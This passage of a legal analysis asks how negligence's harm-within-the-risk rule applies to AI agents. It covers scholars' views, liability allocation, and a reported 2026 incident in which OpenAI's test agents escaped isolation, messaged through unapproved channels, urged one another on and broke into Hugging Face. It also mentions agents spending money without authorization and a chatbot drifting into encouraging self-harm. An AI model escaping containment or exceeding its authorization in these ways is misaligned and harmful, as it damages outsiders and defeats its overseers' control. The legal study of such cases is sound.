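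Abungu gives a different reason why unpredictability should not excuse developers, which is that they chose it. Engineers work by abstraction, defining a component by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them, and leaving out everything else. Abungu takes this idea from the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and colleagues, who use the example of a coffee machine. Its designer treats water and beans as inputs and coffee as the output, and does not ask where the beans come from.

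AI developers make choices of the same sort. They could build simple decision trees or rule-based systems, whose workings people can inspect. They usually prefer large neural networks, which are more accurate but much harder to understand. When they train a model by reinforcement learning, they specify a reward but not how the model should obtain it, so they give up control over how it handles each situation. Abungu calls these "abstraction choices" and argues that a developer who makes them should not be able to use the resulting opacity as a defense.

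Abungu considers three objections:

- **Unpredictability is intrinsic to advanced AI.** Abungu replies that developers could reduce it by making different choices, and that ignoring known risks is itself a choice.
- **Companies spend heavily on making their models easier to interpret.** Abungu regards this as an attempt to repair a problem they created by putting performance first.
- **The whole industry builds AI this way.** Courts have long held that a customary practice can still be careless.

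The reply to the first objection is the least convincing. Nobody can build a general-purpose agent out of decision trees, so for these products the choice is often whether to build them at all. Abungu comes close to admitting this, writing that the risks of abstraction are inseparable from its benefits. The argument also shows only that developers accepted the risk of surprises, which does not make any particular surprise foreseeable. It works better as a policy reason for making developers bear the cost. Abungu compares it with cases in which courts shifted the burden of proof to a defendant whose own conduct had made the facts hard to prove. In one of them, *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard to witness what happened.

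Abungu's proposed reform is narrower than the argument for it. It applies only to suits against developers for personal injuries caused by their highly autonomous agents, and it changes only the element of duty. It would not change the approach in states such as Oregon, where courts effectively presume foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty unless policy reasons defeat it, and under the reform they would accept such reasons only in extraordinary cases, such as a threat to national security. The biggest change would come in states such as New York, where judges examine the facts of each case before finding a duty. Those judges would instead treat any personal injury resulting from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable.

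Abungu illustrates this with a hospital that uses an agent to schedule treatments and assign operating rooms. The agent wrongly moves a critical cardiac patient down the list, and the patient dies. The developer argues that no reasonable developer could have anticipated the interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data that caused the error. Where judges examine duty case by case, this argument might end the claim before trial. Under Abungu's proposal, the developer would owe a duty because the patient died from a malfunction, and the claim would go on to breach and causation.

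But the developer can make the same argument again when the court reaches scope of liability, and its success will again depend on the description:

| Risk as described | Could a developer have foreseen it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's planning will interact with this hospital's data and push a cardiac patient down the list | Probably not | The risk never gets onto the list, and the family loses |
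| The agent will wrongly delay urgent treatment | Yes | The death is within the risk |
| The agent will malfunction and injure someone | Yes | The death is within the risk, and so is almost any other injury the agent causes |

Abungu would leave this choice to juries, reasoning that existing law on proximate cause does not seem to systematically disadvantage plaintiffs. The evidence for this is mixed. Abungu lists three ways a plaintiff can lose on proximate cause: the type of injury was unforeseeable, it happened through an unexpected chain of events, or the plaintiff was outside the zone of foreseeable risk. If an unexpected chain of events could defeat a claim by itself, nearly every plaintiff injured by an AI agent's novel behavior would risk losing.

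The cases favor plaintiffs more than the list does. For the chain of events, Abungu cites *Bunting v. Hogsett*, in which a collision sent a railroad engine around a circular track until it struck a passenger in a second crash. For the zone of risk, Abungu cites a 1938 case in which a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which killed a bystander while the taxi was being removed. Abungu reports that both courts held the harm foreseeable. Together with *Hughes* and *Derdiarian*, these cases suggest that a strange mechanism alone should not defeat the claim by the patient's family.

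Abungu's confidence in juries is harder to support. It rests on the legal tests that juries apply rather than on a study of their verdicts, and those tests don't specify how generally to describe the risk. Some cases also never reach a jury. The trial judge in *Thompson v. Kaczinski* dismissed the trampoline claim partly on proximate cause, and it took two appeals to revive it. A judge who finds a duty under Abungu's proposal could still describe the risk narrowly and dismiss the case because the harm fell outside it. Abungu acknowledges that the argument about abstraction choices bears on how far a developer's responsibility extends, but gives priority to duty because more claims fail on that element.

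### If the risk is that "the AI may misbehave"

The main objection to describing the risk broadly is that the rule would then exclude almost no harms. Suppose the hospital agent's developer carelessly skipped testing whether the agent confuses drugs with similar names. Months later, the agent turns off the heating in a ward, and a patient develops hypothermia. If the risk is described as "the agent may misbehave", the developer is liable for the hypothermia, although the skipped test had nothing to do with heating. The rule would still exclude an injury to a technician whose foot was crushed by a falling server, since that injury involves no misbehavior. But a developer that had been careless in any respect would be close to strictly liable for whatever its agent did.

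This objection applies more to Lior and Weil, who want a broad description at this stage, than to Abungu, who wants one only for duty. But Lior's wording suggests a reply. Lior would hold a company liable when the harm belongs to a broad class of risks that any reasonable company "should have taken steps to mitigate". A court can then base the description on those steps by asking which precaution the defendant omitted and what that precaution was for.

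In the hypothermia case, the omitted precaution was a test for drug errors, meant to prevent patients from getting the wrong drug, so the hypothermia is outside the risk. In the cardiac case, suppose the developer should have required a doctor's approval before the agent could postpone an urgent operation. That approval is meant to protect patients from dangerous delays, whatever causes them. The interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data is then only the manner in which the harm came about, like the burning rat, and the family can recover damages. This reasoning justifies the middle description in the table but not the other two.

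The reply fails when the precaution is itself general. Developers monitor agents, release them in stages and build in ways to shut them down partly because they expect failures that they cannot specify in advance. If a developer carelessly omits monitoring, the purpose of that monitoring can fairly be described as catching harmful behavior that nobody predicted. The plaintiff must still prove that monitoring would have caught the failure in time, so factual cause, rather than the harm-within-the-risk rule, is what mostly limits liability. Plaintiffs also have a reason to base their claims on the most general precaution they can.

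Even when a precaution is specific, the risk it guards against may be described in more than one way. In *Doughty*, the precaution was to keep the cover out of the bath. Its purpose could be described as preventing splashes or as preventing molten liquid from burning people, and the worker's claim depended on which description the court chose.

### Hurd and Moore's attack on sorting harms into types

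Hurd and Moore (2002), in *Negligence in the Air*, think these difficulties are fatal to the rule. They describe the focus on a single omitted precaution as a "heuristic shortcut", a habit of lawyers who need something definite to argue about. They say negligence really depends on all the risks and benefits of the conduct and on every precaution the defendant could have taken. Any harm that occurs must have had some chance of occurring, so the risk of it was part of the total that made the conduct negligent. Every harm is therefore within the risk, and the rule excludes nothing. They call this the all-inclusiveness problem.

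Hurd and Moore object to a version of the rule that counts only risks large enough to make the conduct negligent on their own. They give the example of a mother driving a carpool at sixty-five miles an hour who keeps looking away from the road to change the children's cassette tapes. The risks to the children, other drivers, hitchhikers and animals are each small, but together they are a good reason to pull over. If she ran into the car in front, it would be absurd to excuse her because the risk of hitting it did not justify stopping on its own.

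Counting only the risks that were *needed* to make the conduct negligent also gives the wrong result. In the earlier warehouse example, the worker burned in the battery fire could recover because it took all three faults to justify tests costing $75,000. Suppose instead that the tests cost $40,000. Speeding alone, at $50,000 in expected harm, justifies them, and the other two risks, which total $35,000, are neither needed nor enough. The burned worker would lose, even though skipping the tests is more careless when they are cheaper. Hurd and Moore argue that a defendant should not escape liability for a small risk just because it also created a large one.

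Courts can avoid this result by being less strict about which risks belong on the list. According to Kowert, the modern trend is to ask only whether the harm was among the array of risks that would lead to a finding of breach, not whether that harm would have been enough by itself. The battery fire would then count at either price. Courts would need another way to exclude very remote risks, perhaps by ignoring those below a certain probability. Hurd and Moore object that this turns the rule into an ordinary foreseeability test. If comment j is right that the two tests seldom give different results, courts could accept that, but they would lose the rule's explanation of why the hunter is not liable for the broken toe.

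Hurd and Moore's other objection is that a risk has no single correct description. Suppose someone carelessly overwinds the plaintiff's antique clock. A passing driver sees this through the window, is distracted and crashes into the plaintiff's car. The risk of overwinding the clock could be described as "damage to the plaintiff's property", which covers the damage to the car, or as "damage to the plaintiff's clock", which doesn't. Both descriptions are accurate, so Hurd and Moore conclude that choosing between them is arbitrary.

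This claim goes too far, because a description can be accurate without giving the reason for a precaution. People avoid overwinding clocks because the spring may break, and the broader description is true only because a clock is property. So asking why people take the precaution excludes the car, but it does not decide *Doughty*, where both descriptions give a good reason for keeping the cover out of the bath. The description problem therefore arises mostly in close cases, and new kinds of AI failure are likely to produce many of those.

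In such cases, a judge's sense of fairness may decide the matter. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, call foreseeability "nebulous and pliable" and note that courts sometimes declare an injury unforeseeable because holding the defendant liable seems unfair or undesirable. Many experts and AI companies have warned publicly of serious misuse, so it is harder to call such misuse unforeseeable. But some courts have shielded gun makers even from liability for *foreseeable* misuse, partly because they thought it would be bad for society or hard for courts to administer. States have differed widely over gun makers, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect they could differ over AI developers too. The cardiac patient's family might get a jury trial in one state and have its claim dismissed in another.

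## Applying the rule when several parties or an independent act are involved

In the hospital example, the developer of the scheduling agent could argue that a later mistake by the hospital or a doctor was the real cause of the patient's death. Section 34 of the Restatement (Third) applies when an independent act or a force of nature is also a factual cause of the harm, and it uses the same test as section 29. A later act therefore does not end liability merely because it was more blameworthy or came closer to the injury.

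Suppose a landlord neglects a broken lock on the front door of an apartment building, and a burglar walks in and attacks a tenant. Although the burglar committed a crime, the attack is within the risk because locks are meant to keep burglars out. Suppose instead that the lock works, but the landlord has left ice on the steps. A tenant slips, and a passing robber attacks her while she is down. The ice helped cause the attack, but the attack is outside the risk because landlords do not clear ice to prevent robberies. The same rule applies to forces of nature. The storm in *Thompson v. Kaczinski* did not excuse the trampoline's owners, because wind is a reason to tie a trampoline down.

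In older cases, courts asked whether the later act was a "superseding cause", one that relieves the first actor of liability. Section 442 of the Restatement (Second) lists factors for deciding this, including how extraordinary the act looks in hindsight and whether it was wrongful. Courts that still use these factors have more discretion to excuse a developer.

### Misuse by a user and surprises from the agent

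A user who deliberately misuses an agent commits an independent act in the ordinary sense. Suppose a developer carelessly omits a safeguard that would stop its agent from helping people attack computer systems. A user has the agent shut down a hospital's network, and a patient dies. The safeguard was meant to prevent such crimes, so both the user and the developer can be liable. Suppose instead that the developer had installed a reasonable safeguard, which the user got around, and that its only carelessness was failing to test whether the agent confuses drug names. The death would then be outside the risk that made the developer's conduct careless.

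When an agent does something harmful that nobody asked for, there may be no later human act. The developer might argue that the agent's own decision was the independent act, but it makes more sense to treat that decision as part of the way the developer's carelessness caused the harm, like the exploding lamp in *Hughes*. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot owe a duty, commit a tort or pay damages. If its decision ended the developer's liability, the victim might have nobody to sue.

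A court that disagreed would probably reach the same result under section 34. Even if it compared the agent's decision to a stranger's act or a storm, it would still have to ask whether the harm came from the risks that made the developer's conduct careless. A developer that should have watched its agent for dangerous decisions cannot escape liability merely because the agent made one. The comparison matters more in states that use the older factors, because a surprising decision may look extraordinary under them.

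Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, also known as AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that it "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The statute took effect in January 2026. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, so a California developer can argue that the harm was outside the risks that made its own conduct careless.

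### Wright's separate limits

Wright (2003), in *The Grounds and Extent of Legal Responsibility*, doubts that a single test can handle all of these cases. Wright argues that the drafters of the Restatements tried for decades to make harm-within-the-risk the only limit on liability, while courts reached results that fit three separate limits. Under these, a defendant does not pay if:

- the harm would have happened anyway without any wrongful conduct;
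- there was a superseding cause; or
- the harm was not part of the "playing out" of a foreseeable risk that made the conduct wrongful. A risk stops playing out when the hazards it created have dissipated.

Wright's risk playout limit depends more on the sequence of events than on the kind of harm. Suppose a speeding warehouse vehicle hits a worker, and the ambulance taking the worker to the hospital crashes and injures the worker again. A speed limiter on the warehouse vehicle isn't meant to prevent ambulance crashes, so section 29 alone might exclude the second injury. The Restatement needs a separate rule, section 35, for harm from efforts to help an injured person. Wright's approach covers the crash without a separate rule because the worker was still dealing with the danger created by the first collision.

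With AI agents, this limit would matter most when harm continues after the agent has stopped. If an agent leaks a company's passwords and a thief uses them the next day, the risk created by the leak still exists. But suppose the company changes its passwords, and months later a thief who read about the leak in the news breaks in by an unrelated route. The leak is a factual cause of the break-in because it gave the thief the idea, but the risk it created had already ended.

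A separate limit for superseding causes is less attractive because it could let a defendant escape liability when a later act was strange enough, even if the harm was within the risk. Developers would often make that argument about their agents. However, Wright thinks it would be reasonable to make defendants prove that one of the limits applies. That would help plaintiffs in AI cases, because the developer usually has the best records of what its agent did.

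### Dividing fault between developer and user

Under Section 34, several parties can be liable for one injury, and juries in most states then assign each a share of the fault. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, argues that foreseeability is little help in assigning these shares. Yao takes seriously Lior's point that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class, but replies that such broad foreseeability can at most show that someone owed a duty. The developer who built an agent and the user who gave it broad discretion both knew that agents misbehave, so a jury cannot use this knowledge to decide how much each should pay.

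Yao would instead use the log of the interaction to find where the agent departed from what people had authorized. The idea draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people act together by fitting their plans to one another. Yao does not claim that AI agents truly share plans with people, only that they behave enough as if they did for courts to borrow rules about people who work together. There are three types of interaction, and one of them, collaborative planning, has two forms:

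| Interaction | Rules Yao would borrow | Who is likely to be liable |
|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use: the person controls each step | Product defects and failure to warn | The maker, if the tool is defective |
| Collaborative planning: the agent chooses how to reach the person's goal | Independent contractors | The developer or deployer, with a share for a user who knowingly gave it too much authority |
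| Collaborative planning: the person acts on the AI's advice | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The developer if the system hid its uncertainty, the user if it did not |
| Autonomous drift: the agent substitutes a goal of its own | An employee's "frolic", and strict liability for defective products | The developer |

In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao classes this as collaborative planning because the sponsorship was a means to Heyneman's goal, although he had not authorized it. A client is not usually liable for the methods an independent contractor chooses, so Yao would look for liability first in whoever let the agent commit large sums without asking.

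Autonomous drift is different because no chain of steps connects the harm to anything the user wanted. Yao's example is a companion chatbot that gradually begins to encourage a vulnerable user's self-harm. An employer is not liable when an employee abandons work for a "frolic", and Yao reasons that the user is likewise not responsible for the chatbot's drift. Strict product liability then falls on the developer.

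Yao's approach works well with section 29 when the missing precaution is a request for confirmation. People want an agent to ask before it spends money so that they can prevent unintended spending. A loss like Heyneman's, though only financial, is therefore an obvious risk of skipping that step.

The borrowed rules provide weaker support for holding the developer liable. A contractor who does harm, or an employee who does so on a frolic, is personally liable, but an AI agent cannot be, and neither rule makes the developer liable in its place. For that, Yao must rely on product liability and the developer's control over the design. The line between an unauthorized means and a new goal also depends on how a court describes the goal, which brings back the level-of-generality problem. Yao concedes that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions. Yao also concedes that the company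 most likely to be sued often controls the logs, and would let courts hold missing or selective logs against it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Dividing fault between developer and user is unnecessary when they are the same company, as they were in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the tests ran under reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to keep the models off the internet. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Stuck agents got around the isolation, shared discoveries through unapproved channels and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In an earlier statement, OpenAI (2026) had reported that the agents were looking for solutions to the test.

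Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and brought in forensic specialists.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using an unapproved message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. In early July, agents' activity caused an outage in an internal system. Security staff opened an incident on July 5, fixed some weaknesses and rebuilt the system, and the tests resumed. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders handling that incident did not know how significant the earlier activity was. The company also had monitors for its models' reasoning but was not running them on these tests.

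No court has ruled on a negligence claim over the intrusion. According to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive wants $100 million in computing power instead of a lawsuit. The analysis below therefore concerns a claim Hugging Face could have brought. It does not yet address whether the law protects the kind of loss Hugging Face suffered.

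The first step is to identify possible breaches and the risks behind them:

| Possible breach | What the precaution was for | Main difficulty for Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate isolation | Keeping attacks inside the test | OpenAI had checked the environment, and the agents used flaws nobody knew about |
| No monitoring | Noticing dangerous behavior in time to stop it | Staff might not have acted on an alert |
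| Reduced safeguards | Keeping models from attempting attacks | The test was meant to measure what they could do without them |
| Resuming the tests in July | Preventing a repetition of the earlier behavior | Proving what OpenAI knew or should have known |

OpenAI was testing the models' ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software, so a reasonable tester would expect that the models might find some in the software around them. The particular flaws were unknown, like the chemical reaction in *Doughty*, but they are only the manner in which the harm came about.

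OpenAI's own review supports the case for monitoring. It found that the company's current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Hugging Face would still have to show that monitors available in July would have done the same, and that someone would have stopped the tests. OpenAI could hardly argue that its staff would have ignored the alert, but their response to the signs in May leaves some doubt about whether they would have acted on it.

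The kind of harm is the easiest step for most of these theories. Breaking into outsiders' computers is the main danger of letting a model with hacking skills reach the internet. Such a model endangers any system it can reach, so Hugging Face is not in Helen Palsgraf's position, even if OpenAI did not think of Hugging Face in particular.

The theory about resuming the tests is less simple. If OpenAI could reasonably have seen the July problem as a mere outage, the risk of resuming was another outage, and the intrusion was a different kind of harm. That description is hard to defend given the internet access that staff had seen in May and the weaknesses that the security team found in July.

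Some people had left Hugging Face credentials exposed in public, and the agents exploited flaws in software that other companies, including Hugging Face, had written. These independent acts contributed to the harm but should not end OpenAI's liability under section 34, since attackers routinely exploit other people's mistakes and isolation is partly meant to guard against that. A jury could still reduce Hugging Face's damages if Hugging Face was itself careless. One agent also hesitated to attack a real company, then proceeded after another agent posted a go-ahead. A court should treat that message as part of what OpenAI failed to contain, since it was not a human decision.

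If nothing had gone wrong before July 8, the theory about resuming the tests would no longer apply, and OpenAI could more easily defend its decision not to monitor them. The isolation theory would still apply, because it depends on the purpose of the tests and not on how earlier ones went. The warnings make both the company's carelessness and factual cause easier to prove, since the intrusion would not have happened if the tests had stayed stopped. The leaders' ignorance is a weak defense, because courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in their jobs.

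### Economic loss and damaged data

Hugging Face's claim might fail before a court reached these questions. Section 29 covers physical harm, which section 4 defines as harm to the human body, to land and buildings, or to tangible personal property. The costs of investigating the intrusion, replacing credentials and rebuilding systems look purely economic. The American Law Institute's Restatement on economic harm starts from the position that nobody has a general duty to avoid causing such losses unintentionally. One reason is that a single careless act can cause economic losses to a huge number of people. Wright also treats this as a limit on duty, the first of the five elements, so the claim would fail on that element.

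Hugging Face could reply that the agents damaged its property. Courts disagree about whether damage to data counts as property damage, and some of the best-known decisions interpret insurance policies, so they are only indirect guides to negligence law. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal court in Arizona held that computers had suffered physical damage when a power failure erased their programming, although the hardware still worked. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), a federal appeals court held that data and software are not tangible property.

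Even the Arizona decision may not help with data that an intruder copies, because the owner still has the original in working order. Hugging Face's best argument would be about the machines it had to rebuild. If the agents had instead disabled a hospital's equipment and a patient had died, the harm would be a bodily injury, and the outcome would probably depend on the analysis of breach and risk.

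### Lawsuits and legislation

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29, 2026, over the intrusion. Hugging Face is not a party. The nonprofit sued under California's hacking and unfair-competition laws and seeks an order against further unauthorized access, not damages. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, it alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "willful blindness". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Because the suit does not rely on negligence, the court could decide it without considering section 29.

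No reported judgment appears to have applied the harm-within-the-risk rule to an AI agent. The closest litigation concerns chatbots, and the alleged harm comes through what a chatbot told someone, not through actions it took itself. These cases include *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, over a fourteen-year-old's suicide, and twelve California cases against OpenAI that a court coordinated in February 2026 (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026).

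The White House would nevertheless rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress the best guarantee of safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate". This policy depends on victims being able to win. Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, which is hard to find when an agent acts on its own.

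In autumn 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed amending that statute. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), their bill has separate tests for operators and developers. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent was *capable* of it.

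The developer test would largely settle how generally to describe the risk, since a developer could be liable without foreseeing any particular intrusion. The proposal could also help victims with economic losses, because the statute counts the cost of responding to an intrusion as a loss. But the statute currently rules out civil suits over negligently designed software, so the change would be substantial.

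The bill's prospects are uncertain. At a hearing on September 30, most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee stressed competition with China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that state tort law is flexible enough to apply to AI, but he also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Stanciuc reports that a draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, would also make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. An earlier bill from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, the AI LEAD Act, would class AI systems as products, according to Hawley's office (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

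The American Law Institute is also working on the question through a project on civil liability for AI, which it began in 2024 with Geistfeld as lead drafter. The project will produce Principles, which the Institute uses to recommend rules where a Restatement would have few court decisions to draw on. Courts will be free to ignore the Principles, just as Nebraska's supreme court has so far largely ignored section 29.
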